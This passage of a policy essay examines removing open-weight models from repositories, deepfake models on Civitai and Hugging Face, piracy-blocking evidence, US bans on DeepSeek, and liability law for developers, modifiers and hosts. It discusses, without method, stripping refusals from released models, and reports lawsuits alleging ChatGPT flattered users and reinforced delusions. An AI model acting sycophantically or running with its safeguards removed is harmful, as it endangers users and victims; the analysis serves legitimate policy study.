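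| Cloud companies that rent out machines | Check the customer, end the rental | The same export rules | They seldom know which model a customer runs |
| Apps that run models on a personal computer | Leave a model out of the app's own catalogue | Ordinary consumer and criminal law | They usually run any compatible file |

Hugging Face lets uploaders "gate" a model, requiring people to give their contact details, and sometimes wait for approval, before downloading it. This can discourage casual users and leaves a record of who took the file. But gating is the uploader's choice, and anyone who passes the check can post the file somewhere else. ModelScope, which Alibaba runs from China, offers many of the same models and is beyond the reach of an American order.

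Removing a model also requires the host to recognise it. A repository can compare files by their hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents, but changing a single weight produces a different hash. To find altered copies, the host has to rely on names and descriptions, compare the weights or test what each model does. Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025, according to figures cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, so its staff can't examine them one by one.

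### Deepfake models on two repositories

Image generators provide the best direct evidence of what hosts can achieve, because people already misuse altered copies on a large scale. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted models made to produce pictures of particular real people, mainly on Civitai, a popular repository for image models where uploaders can tag a model "Celebrity". By December 2024, 34,439 models had this tag, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. That is about 430 downloads per model, or 570,000 a month in total.

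About 80% of these models are LoRA adapters, small files that adjust a base model such as Stable Diffusion or Flux without replacing its weights. Guidance on Civitai recommends using 20 to 30 pictures of the person, and according to one online tutorial, training takes 15 minutes on a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. Someone who can't find a ready-made adapter can still make one, but has to collect the pictures, get suitable hardware and learn the method. This takes an afternoon instead of a single click, so removing ready-made adapters is a real obstacle for impulsive users but only a small one for determined users.

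The researchers also examined about 2,000 deepfake models built on Stable Diffusion and Flux, and found that 96% depicted women. Some of the people depicted on Civitai were not well known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images, so they inferred each model's purpose from its labels. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude". Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit labels. The number of models is a good measure of how easily people could get them, but it doesn't show how many sexual images people made with them, and it omits models that people exchange in private groups.

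Hugging Face had far fewer deepfake models than Civitai. They made up 0.3% of the Stable Diffusion models that Hawkins and colleagues examined on Hugging Face and 11% of those on Civitai. For the newer Flux models, the shares were 14% on Hugging Face and 35% on Civitai. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represents, but nearly 200 deepfake models were still available there. Civitai's rules dealt mainly with the pictures displayed on its site, so an uploader could comply by choosing modest samples. Hugging Face's stricter rule may explain part of the difference, but Civitai also attracted a community that wanted such models, and the researchers selected models somewhat differently on the two sites.

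Civitai was more successful with a category it actively searched for. It reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making sexual images of children and was removing about five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site that were designed to produce photorealistic images of minors. A host can evidently keep a type of model off its own site if it tries. But Casper and colleagues note that altered open-weight models remain the most common tools for making sexual images of children, so many offenders presumably get their models elsewhere or make their own.

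Banning uploaders may be more efficient than removing models one at a time. Of the 2,804 accounts that posted the "Celebrity" models, half had posted 96% of them, about 23 per account, and one had posted 975. The remaining accounts had posted only one model each. A banned uploader can open another account unless the repository checks identities, but rebuilding a large collection takes time.

### Pressure through payments, and laws against the tools

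A repository that charges its users needs a company to process their card payments. Payment firms can refuse a client even when no law requires it, which gives them considerable power over a commercial site but much less over the people who make the models. Civitai's users can tip model makers in a currency called Buzz. Deepfake models had collected tips worth about $1,500 in total, or roughly four cents per model, so few of their makers can have been motivated by money.

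In May 2025 Civitai removed all models of real people. It was losing its card processor, and said that prospective payment partners required the change, though it also cited new laws. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face, about a seventh of the number tagged "Celebrity" the previous December. The others may have moved to less prominent sites or become harder to find. These figures suggest that payment pressure can remove the largest collection within days and that part of it soon reappears elsewhere, but they don't show how many people stopped using such models.

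Payment pressure works across borders because a few card networks serve most of the world. But a payment firm can press a site to drop lawful adult material as easily as abusive material, and the site cannot appeal to a court first. The pressure does not work on free file-sharing networks, which take no card payments. It should work better against someone who sells online access to a model stripped of its safeguards, because that seller needs regular income from many customers. The seller could avoid the card networks by taking cryptocurrency, but this would put off some casual customers.

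Legislators have begun to act against the tools as well as the images. The EU's ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent is too recent for its effect to have been measured, and it is unclear whether an adapter, which does nothing without a base model, counts as a "system". In 2025 the UK government proposed making it a crime to possess, create or distribute an AI tool designed to produce sexual images of children. A possession offence would cover copies on private disks, which a removal order to a repository can't reach, but police would have to find those copies to enforce it.

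Hawkins and colleagues note that the EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosts to have notice-and-takedown procedures for responding to reports of illegal content. For deepfake models, these procedures depend on somebody noticing the model file, and the person it depicts may not learn of it until the images begin to circulate.

### What blocking piracy sites achieved

Nobody has published a comparable before-and-after study of model removals, but copyright researchers have measured what happens when people lose their usual source of pirated films. In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) studied UK court orders that required six internet providers, with 98% of the market between them, to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more video piracy sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. The pirated files stayed online each time, and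 users could get around the blocks with a VPN, which makes them appear to be in another country.

Since the blocks applied to nearly everyone at once, the researchers had no unaffected group of British users for comparison. They compared people according to how much they had used the blocked sites beforehand. In simplified form, they estimated

change in legal viewing = *a* + *b* × earlier use of the blocked sites

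Here *a* is the change in viewing among people who had never used the blocked sites, and *b* is how much more regular users' viewing changed. The method assumes that heavy and light users of piracy sites would have followed similar trends without the blocks.

| Sites blocked | Effect on piracy | Effect on legal viewing |
|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay, 2012 | Users moved to other piracy sites and VPNs | No increase |
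| 19 sites, 2013 | Total piracy fell | Increased, by a similar amount to 2014 |
| 53 sites, 2014 | Total piracy fell | Use of paid streaming rose by 7% to 12% among affected users, and more people took out subscriptions |

*Website Blocking Revisited* (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2016), an earlier analysis of the 2014 block, used monthly data on more than 50,000 UK internet users. It came from a Carnegie Mellon research initiative that has received money from the film industry's trade association, which is a reason for some caution. However, the same researchers reported that blocking The Pirate Bay alone had failed to increase legal viewing.

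Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the effort and risk of finding another site. A person who loses one piracy site probably knows another, but someone who loses 53 has to find an unfamiliar site, learn to use it and risk downloading malware, which makes a paid subscription more attractive. Blocking several sites at once may also persuade people that the authorities are now serious about piracy.

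Their review of earlier research suggests that removing files can curb piracy more than blocking access to them. Closing Megaupload, which stored more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated material, increased sales of blockbuster films. Closing Kino.to, a popular German site that linked to films stored elsewhere, did not reduce total piracy, and new link sites replaced it.

### How far the piracy results apply to models

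A repository stores files, as Megaupload did, but many of its users hold complete copies of a popular model and can put it back online. Removing a model from Hugging Face alone may therefore work more like the block on The Pirate Bay, with users going to ModelScope or a mirror. The British results suggest that the large repositories, mirrors and cloud services would have to drop a model at about the same time. Some casual users would then give up, though probably a minority, since even the block on 53 sites only modestly changed most people's legal viewing.

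Acting quickly matters more for models than for films, because someone who has downloaded a model never needs the repository again, while a person who watches pirated films soon wants another and runs into the block again. An order that arrives months after a model's release mostly stops people who become interested later. At Civitai's average download rate, removing every "Celebrity" model at the end of 2024 would have prevented about 570,000 downloads in the following month, but would not have affected the 14.9 million already made.

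Film pirates also had a good legal alternative, because streaming services offer many of the same films. A programmer who loses access to a cheap Chinese model can likewise switch to another model. Someone who wants sexual pictures of a colleague has no lawful service to switch to, so a smaller share of these users may give up than of film pirates.

The value of a partial reduction also depends on the harm. If a tenth fewer people made deepfakes, there would probably be noticeably fewer victims. If about a tenth fewer people had access to a model that could help make a biological weapon, the benefit would be small unless those who lost access included the one person who would have used it to make one.

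### Government bans on DeepSeek

American restrictions on Chinese models have gone furthest in government purchasing. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they already had. The order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) dates the order to 24 July 2026, although DHS released it only on 19 October. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), agencies can ask for an exception, for instance to protect a critical function, and DHS will review the order every year. National security systems come under separate authorities.

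The Pentagon's information systems agency had begun blocking DeepSeek earlier, on 28 January 2025, and the Navy, NASA and several states followed with their own limits, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. Three South Korean ministries blocked the service on government computers in February 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

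The DHS order is chiefly meant to protect government data. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* reports the department's concern that information typed into DeepSeek's service could reach servers in China, where the authorities have wide powers to demand it. This is a good reason not to use the hosted service, but it applies much less to weights downloaded to an isolated government server, which would send nothing to China. DHS also warned, however, that the models themselves might contain malware or other weaknesses. The order does not apply to private companies or individuals, and it wasn't designed to stop them misusing a copied model.

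The order also shows how hard it is to define a ban on models that other people build on. DeepSeek is the only developer it names. According to NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, Reuters reported in September 2026 that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. Buyers also may not know which model a product is built on. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, which isn't apparent from the name.

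### Proposals to restrict private use

*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reported that, after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, American officials were considering wider restrictions, partly to prevent a serious cyberattack. The Commerce Department had already considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, according to an Axios report summarised in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Companies need a licence to export certain goods and technology to anyone on this list. This requirement is poorly suited to restricting downloads of Chinese models, which bring technology into the United States. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) calls the idea of export controls on imports puzzling.

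Officials also discussed declaring a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict commercial dealings with foreigners. That law exempts "informational materials", and federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020. A court might or might not treat model weights as informational materials.

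Just Security suggests that a company whose intellectual property has been stolen should go to the International Trade Commission, which can exclude infringing goods from the country. But in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the commission's power covers physical articles, not data sent electronically, so the commission probably could not exclude a download. Congress could create a clearer power over model files, but such a law might face the same constitutional objections as a ban on publishing weights.

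By 18 November 2026 officials had not restricted private use. A Reuters report carried by NDTV described a milder proposal to make American companies disclose on their websites any use of Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. The officials hoped that publicity would discourage companies from using the models without angering the industry or Beijing. Disclosure would help the government see who depends on these models, but it would not affect misuse, because criminals would not disclose which models they use.

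A full ban would affect many lawful users. According to an article in The National Law Review, Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the text processed in mid-2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects users with many models. That figure overstates their share of all AI use, because people who go directly to ChatGPT or Claude don't appear in OpenRouter's data. The same article reports that about 40% of new derivatives on Hugging Face are based on Qwen. If a ban covered derivatives, companies would have to trace the ancestry of models whose makers may not have recorded it.

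China may limit the supply of advanced models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes draft rules that would control exports of some of them. The criteria include training compute of 10²⁶ FLOP, a size of two trillion weights, or a global top-ten place on relevant leaderboards. Kimi K3 exceeds the size criterion. The consultation ran until 15 November 2026, and the final rules will determine which transfers need approval.

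The draft would not restrict access through websites and online services. If China adopted it in this form, foreigners might keep access to the hosted versions of the best Chinese models but lose the downloadable ones. The developers could then monitor users and refuse requests. American companies using the hosted models would also have to send their data to the developers' servers, the practice that worried DHS most.

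### Whether only lawful users would obey

Most critics of a ban doubt that anyone could enforce it. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) reported in July that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. Tony Peng, an AI reporter quoted by MacCarthy, argues that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers.

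MacCarthy would instead ban any model, Chinese or American, that fails a safety assessment. He replies that governments prohibit guns, copyright infringement and child abuse images even though some people ignore these laws. He also argues that anyone who wants a banned model would have to get it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. He thinks a ban would push dangerous models underground, where most people don't want to go.

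"Would have to" is too strong, because ModelScope, foreign cloud companies and file-sharing networks are also available, and a small model runs on a laptop. MacCarthy acknowledges that facilities and customers outside American jurisdiction are the real enforcement problem. But Peng's objection is also too strong, because it holds only if everyone who would misuse a model is determined enough to look for it abroad, and the British blocks suggest that many ordinary rule-breakers are not.

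A ban could affect casual users most. If the main repositories removed a dangerous model and the copies stripped of its safeguards, and the companies that run models for customers refused to offer them, these users would have to search less familiar sites. To run a model the size of Kimi K3, they would also need about 18 data-centre chips. A ban would work less well on a small model, which friends can share on a memory stick.

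A criminal group could download the model file from a Chinese site and upload it to rented machines. A company that runs models for its customers knows which models it offers, but one that only rents out machines would have to inspect a customer's files or memory to find out what is running. The group could encrypt the file or alter a few weights so that its hash no longer matched any on a list. Routine inspection of memory would also expose lawful customers' private data. Identity checks would make renting machines somewhat harder, since the group would need false names or a foreign supplier, but they are unlikely to stop it.

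A ban would not hinder a state at all, since its government could download any published model from a foreign host.

How much misuse this prevents, relative to the burden on lawful users, therefore depends on which models the ban covers. A ban on all Chinese models would take useful tools from companies like Airbnb while leaving equally capable American open-weight models available for misuse. A ban on particular models that failed a test for serious biological capabilities would affect far fewer lawful users. It would also give repositories a short, definite list to act on before the files spread widely.

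### Whether misuse moves out of sight

A restriction could also make matters worse by driving people where nobody can observe them. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that this is likely when a government restricts access without offering a supervised alternative. He expects some people to use informal channels, some countries to depend more on foreign cloud companies, and demand to move to providers outside Western regulation.

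His data offer only weak support for this. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips before American authorities broke it up. The case shows that some buyers evaded the chip controls, but not how many others the controls stopped, and chips are much harder to move than files. He also cites a survey by the consultancy Gartner of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. That figure combines suspicion with evidence, and it concerns workplace rules rather than laws. It also includes leaders from organisations where nearly all employees may obey the rule.

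Gomes's other evidence is the growth of Hugging Face and of apps such as Ollama and LM Studio, which run models on personal computers. This shows that people can easily use models where no provider monitors them. But the growth happened while the models were freely available, so restrictions on them can't have caused it. None of these data measure use both before and after a restriction.

The British piracy studies make that comparison, and they support part of his argument. Displacement cancelled the effect of blocking one site but not of blocking many, so its size seems to depend on how many alternatives remain and how good they are. The models that moved from Civitai to Hugging Face went to a larger public site with a stricter rule on consent, not to a less visible one.

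Whether displacement outweighs the benefit also depends on how much the original company could see. Let *v* be the share of misusers whom that company detects and stops, *m* the share who continue elsewhere after a restriction, and *w* the share who are detected and stopped there. The restriction reduces undetected misuse if

*m*(1 − *w*) < 1 − *v*

Suppose nobody detects misuse in the new place, so *w* is zero. A repository records downloads but can't see what people do with a model on their own computers, so it might detect 2% of misusers. Removing the model would then reduce undetected misuse if fewer than 98% of misusers continued elsewhere. The provider of a hosted model might detect half of misusers, so driving them away would reduce undetected misuse only if fewer than half continued elsewhere. These percentages are invented, but they show why displacement is a serious objection to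 closing a well-monitored service and a much weaker one to removing a file from a public repository.

The formula leaves out lawful users, who are central to Gomes's case. He cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips used for AI. Elsewhere, a hospital or a ministry may have to choose between a small downloaded model on an ordinary server and a foreign company's online service. A broad restriction on downloads would leave only the online service.

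Gomes thinks monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more people within a system that somebody can audit. The piracy results make this plausible, because blocking worked when viewers had a legal service to turn to. A government that asked repositories to remove a dangerous model could pay for vaccine researchers or security teams to use it under supervision, so that they had less reason to look for an unofficial copy. Supervised access would be no use to people who wanted the model to cause harm, and the effect of removal on them would still depend on how hard the remaining copies were to find and run.

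## Making developers, modifiers and hosts liable for harm

Orders to repositories and cloud companies are meant to keep a dangerous model away from people who would misuse it. Liability applies after the harm, when the victim sues those who contributed to it. A company that expects to lose such cases has a reason to take care beforehand. Unlike a regulatory fine, which can follow any breach of the rules, damages can be claimed only when someone has been harmed.

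Legislators who rely on liability do not have to choose the safeguards themselves. A Senate Judiciary Committee summary of one US bill presents this as an advantage, since the bill prescribes no particular steps but makes companies answer for their choices. This is attractive for open-weight models because developers usually know more than legislators about which safeguards will last. But the threat of liability works only if victims can find out whom to sue, prove their case and collect damages.

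### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

A person is negligent if they fail to take reasonable care and this failure causes harm. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand gave a rule for how much care is reasonable. A precaution is due when

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and P is the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of the loss.

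Suppose a developer spends $50 million on computing to train a model. Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data might add 1%, so the burden of the precaution (B) is $500,000. If the filter lowers the probability of a $1 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, the expected harm it prevents (P × L) is $1 million, and a developer who leaves it out is negligent. If the filter lowers the probability by only 0.01 percentage points, P × L is $100,000 and the developer may leave it out. A court would have to choose between such estimates with almost no record of past accidents. B should also include what lawful users lose because of the filter.

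Under strict liability, a defendant pays for harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts have traditionally applied this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. The court does not need to judge whether the defendant was careful, and a company that pays for all the harm it causes has a reason to consider whether to carry out the activity at all.

Product liability makes the manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. The victim must prove the defect but not carelessness. If the alleged defect is in the design, the victim often has to show that a safer design was available, which involves much of the same argument as whether the manufacturer took reasonable care.

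### One attack and four possible defendants

A hypothetical case shows how these rules apply to a copied model. A developer publishes the weights of a model that refuses to help with hacking. Someone else removes the refusals and uploads the modified model to a repository. A criminal downloads it and uses it to write ransomware, which locks a hospital's files. A patient dies because her doctors cannot see her records, and the hospital loses $20 million.

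The criminal's liability is easy to establish, since the attack on the hospital was deliberate. But ransomware gangs often operate from abroad under false names, so the family and the hospital will look for someone else to sue.

In principle, the modifier is a promising defendant. A negligence claim requires harm of a foreseeable kind and a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to be careful towards people in the victim's position. Anyone who advertises a model that refuses nothing can foresee that criminals will use it. The modifier will argue that the criminal's decision broke the chain of causation. Courts often accept this argument when the crime was unforeseeable, but not when the risk of that sort of crime is what made the earlier conduct careless. A bigger difficulty is that many modifiers are hobbyists who use pseudonyms and have little money.

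The claim against the repository's operator is weaker because the operator may host millions of models and know nothing about this one. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and the operator would argue that an uploaded model is such information.

Victims have avoided Section 230 by suing over a service's own design. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child. On 9 June 2026 the judge let the verdict stand because there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design features caused harm regardless of its content, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal. The same argument would be harder to make against a model repository, because the harm comes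 from the uploaded file itself. European law gives hosts less protection once they know about illegal content, so a repository that ignored a specific warning would be more likely to be held liable there.

The developer usually has the most money, and the claim against it is the most disputed. People generally have no duty to control strangers, but victims can argue that the developer itself created the risk by releasing the weights. The developer can hardly call the removal of refusals unforeseeable, since researchers were already doing it in 2023. It can point out that two other people made deliberate choices between the release and the attack. It can also argue that the derivative was no longer its product, because manufacturers are usually not responsible for substantial changes that they could not foresee. The victims' best answer is to define the defect as refusals that anyone can remove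 in minutes, because that defect was already present when the model was released.

Anyone who sues the modifier, the repository or the developer must also prove that the criminal used this model. Ransomware does not identify the model used to write it. The police may find the modified model on a seized computer, but no provider has a record of the conversations, as there would be with a hosted model. If the criminal had three models, the victims may be unable to show which one was used for the attack.

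Courts have occasionally relaxed this requirement. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let women whose mothers had taken the drug DES recover damages from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. But AI models differ greatly in their abilities and safeguards, while DES was much the same whoever made it.

The developer can also argue that its release made no difference, because the criminal would otherwise have downloaded an equally capable model. A court might reject this argument, but each comparable release makes it more convincing and makes liability harder to establish.

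### The EU's revised product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) removes some of these difficulties. It covers products that enter the EU market after 8 December 2026, so most models published earlier fall outside it. The directive treats software as a product. An introductory passage reproduced by Lexaris treats AI providers as manufacturers, but does not count information or "mere source code" as products. A court would probably count model weights as a product because they function as a program, though a developer might argue that they are only information.

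The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A model that costs nothing does not automatically qualify. IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data sometimes counts as commercial. A hobbyist's derivative is probably exempt, but a model that a company publishes to attract customers to its paid services probably is not.

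Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to private property or the loss of private data. In the invented case, the patient's family could sue under it, but the hospital would have to rely on other national law to try to recover its $20 million.

The developer's liability for the derivative may depend on the original model's licence. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product entered the market. The European Union does not allow this defence for a substantial modification within the "manufacturer's control", which includes changes by other people that the manufacturer authorises or consents to. Open licences usually let anyone modify the model, so the family could argue that the developer had authorised the removal of refusals. The developer would reply that a general permission is not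 consent to a particular harmful change, and a licence that prohibited tampering with safeguards would help its case. The directive does not settle this question, which could decide many cases about open weights.

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, becomes its manufacturer. If no product safety rule defines "substantial", a modification qualifies only if it increases or changes the danger and alters the product in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee. Oddly, a developer that predicted the removal of its model's refusals might keep responsibility for the derivative, while one that carelessly failed to predict it could pass that responsibility to the modifier. A court could limit the careless developer's advantage, because it also considers reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether the original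 model was defective.

The criminal's part in the attack matters less than it would in an ordinary negligence case, because a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a defective product and a third party's act together cause the damage. The family could also ask a court to make the developer disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, or its link to the damage, once the victim has shown that the defect or the link is likely. The family would still need to find out which model the criminal used.

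A repository might count as a distributor. If so, it would be liable when no responsible business in the EU could be identified and it failed to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. That would give it a reason to find out who its uploaders are. The European Parliament summarises a separate rule for online platforms as liability for defective products sold on them. That rule applies to platforms where consumers make contracts with traders, so it seems to leave out a free repository.

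The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault under national law. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some circumstances, that a defendant's fault had caused a system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The hospital in the example would therefore depend on the ordinary law of whichever country it sued in.

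### American bills and California's audit law

The U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill from senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a federal right to sue AI developers and "deployers", the people who use or operate a system. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. The bill covers financial injury, so both the hospital and the patient's family could sue.

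Under the bill, a developer would be liable for careless design or inadequate warnings, and strictly liable for a defective product that was unreasonably dangerous under foreseeable misuse. To prove a defective design, a victim would normally have to show that the developer could have adopted a reasonable alternative. For a model that helps with biological weapons, this could be the same model trained on filtered data, but there may be no such alternative for a model that helps with hacking, because nobody yet knows whether filtering works for hacking. A victim might then argue that the developer should have kept the weights private. If courts accepted that as an alternative design, the bill would penalise the open release of any model with serious hacking ability.

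The bill excuses a developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, but a change that the developer reasonably anticipated does not count as one. Removing a model's refusals is such a well-known practice that the excuse would seldom apply. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could be liable in its place, which would make companies more careful about whose models they run. A repository that only stores files may not count as a deployer.

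According to National Law Review, the bill would also allow suits over harm that occurred before it became law. This would compensate victims, but it cannot improve a model that people have already downloaded.

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have let the state's attorney general, but not victims, sue over violations. A violation that caused death, injury or damage could have brought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of compute, the first penalty could have reached $10 million, which is small compared with the $500 million cyberattacks the bill was meant to prevent. The attorney general could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, which would have been a larger threat to developers than the penalties.

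Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes it as the first state framework for independent assessments of AI safety. By 2028 a state agency must set criteria for recognising expert auditors, but developers don't have to hire one. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. An earlier version could have protected developers of certified models in civil cases, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*.

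The change matters a good deal for open weights because an audit of the original model may reveal little about its derivatives. Full protection from liability would have left people harmed by those derivatives with nobody to sue who could pay damages. Under the final text, a developer can still offer the audit as evidence of care, and the victim can respond that the auditors never tried to remove the model's refusals.

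### What courts have decided about AI products

The best-known ruling is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case over a teenager's suicide. The May 2025 order, quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, treated the company's chatbot app as a product so far as the claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* nevertheless describes the question as open. The order only let the claims proceed, and the parties settled before the court decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

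OpenAI faces many similar suits. The San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brings a group of them before one court, and National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) counts twelve. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT was designed to please its users and that this reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which traditional product liability does not cover. The developer of a downloadable model would find that harder to argue, because it supplies a file that people keep and run themselves.

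Victims can also win without proving that software is a product. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* points out that the verdict against Meta and YouTube rested on negligence, and that the court declined to extend product liability to social media.

State governments are also suing developers. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 on ten counts, including strict liability. National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026) warns that companies that fine-tune or deploy models could be sued next, because product liability has long covered component makers and distributors. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

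The suits over a user's violence towards others most resemble the invented case. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes one brought on behalf of a woman whose son killed her after ChatGPT allegedly supported his belief that she was spying on him. Others concern the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Field's (2026) *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company also denied liability for the criminal use of factual information. The court had not decided the matter by 25 November, when OpenAI asked it to dismiss amended versions of the suits (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

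In suits over a Canadian mass shooting, OpenAI denies that it had a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a dangerous user (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). A ruling for the victims would add little to the duties of open-weight developers, because they cannot see users' conversations.

All of these cases concern hosted services. The important case for open weights is a class action over AI-generated sexual images of children. In July 2026 the plaintiffs added Stability AI, which publishes the Stable Diffusion image models, to a suit against Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, according to WXXI News' *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). The plaintiffs allege negligence and defective design, among other claims.

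WHYY's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* quotes the plaintiffs' allegation that an app on the perpetrator's phone relied on Stability AI's tools, which links the company to the harm. Their other allegations concern what the company did before it gave up control of its models. They say it released its first model knowing that the training data included abuse images. CyberScoop reports their claim that version 2.0 had stronger protections, which the company later weakened. The plaintiffs' law firm, Lieff Cabraser, says the company weakened them because the safer version was less popular.

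If the plaintiffs can prove this, they avoid much of the dispute about later modifications, and version 2.0 is their evidence that a safer design was possible. Few people harmed by a copied model will have such a useful comparison. The other advantage of suing a hosted provider is that it can keep records of what its users make. The complaint attributes about 7,000 images of one plaintiff to SpaceXAI's Grok chatbot and criticises how the company reported the user, whereas Stability AI would normally have no record of what people make with its models.

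### How much a defendant expects to pay

Even a good legal claim may give a company little reason to be careful. The payment it should expect after causing harm is roughly

expected payment = *t* × *w* × min(*L*, *A*)

where *t* is the chance that victims trace the harm to the company, *w* is the chance that they then win, *L* is the loss and *A* is the money the company has. Take a loss of $1 billion, a 20% chance of tracing it, a 30% chance of winning and $50 million of assets:

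0.2 × 0.3 × $50 million = $3 million

The company expects to pay 0.3% of the harm. If the disaster has a 1% chance of happening, the public's expected loss is $10 million and the company's expected bill is $30,000. A $500,000 filter that removed the whole risk would prevent far more expected harm than it cost, but the company would lose money by installing it.

The table changes one figure at a time, then all of them. The percentages are again invented.

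| Change | Chance of tracing | Chance of winning | Money available | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% | $50 million | $3 million |
| Strict liability makes winning easier | 20% | 60% | $50 million | $6 million |
| Investigators can usually identify the model | 80% | 30% | $50 million | $12 million |
| The company must insure itself for $500 million | 20% | 30% | $500 million | $30 million |
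| The defendant can pay the whole loss | 20% | 30% | $1 billion | $60 million |
| Easier proof, better tracing and full payment | 80% | 60% | $1 billion | $480 million |

How much money a party has makes the largest difference here, so liability should influence Google or Meta much more than a small laboratory, and an anonymous hobbyist hardly at all. Companies also care about their reputation and legal costs, which the formula leaves out.

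### Insurance, punitive damages and joint liability

Compulsory insurance would provide money for victims, but it encourages care only if the insurer charges less for a safer model. Before release, an insurer could require the developer to pay for a serious attempt to remove the model's safeguards, then base the premium on the result. Critics doubt that insurers can price such a risk with so few past losses, particularly when one modified version of the model could cause thousands of claims at once. After an open release, the insurer also cannot make the developer reduce the risk, whereas it could ask a factory to install sprinklers.

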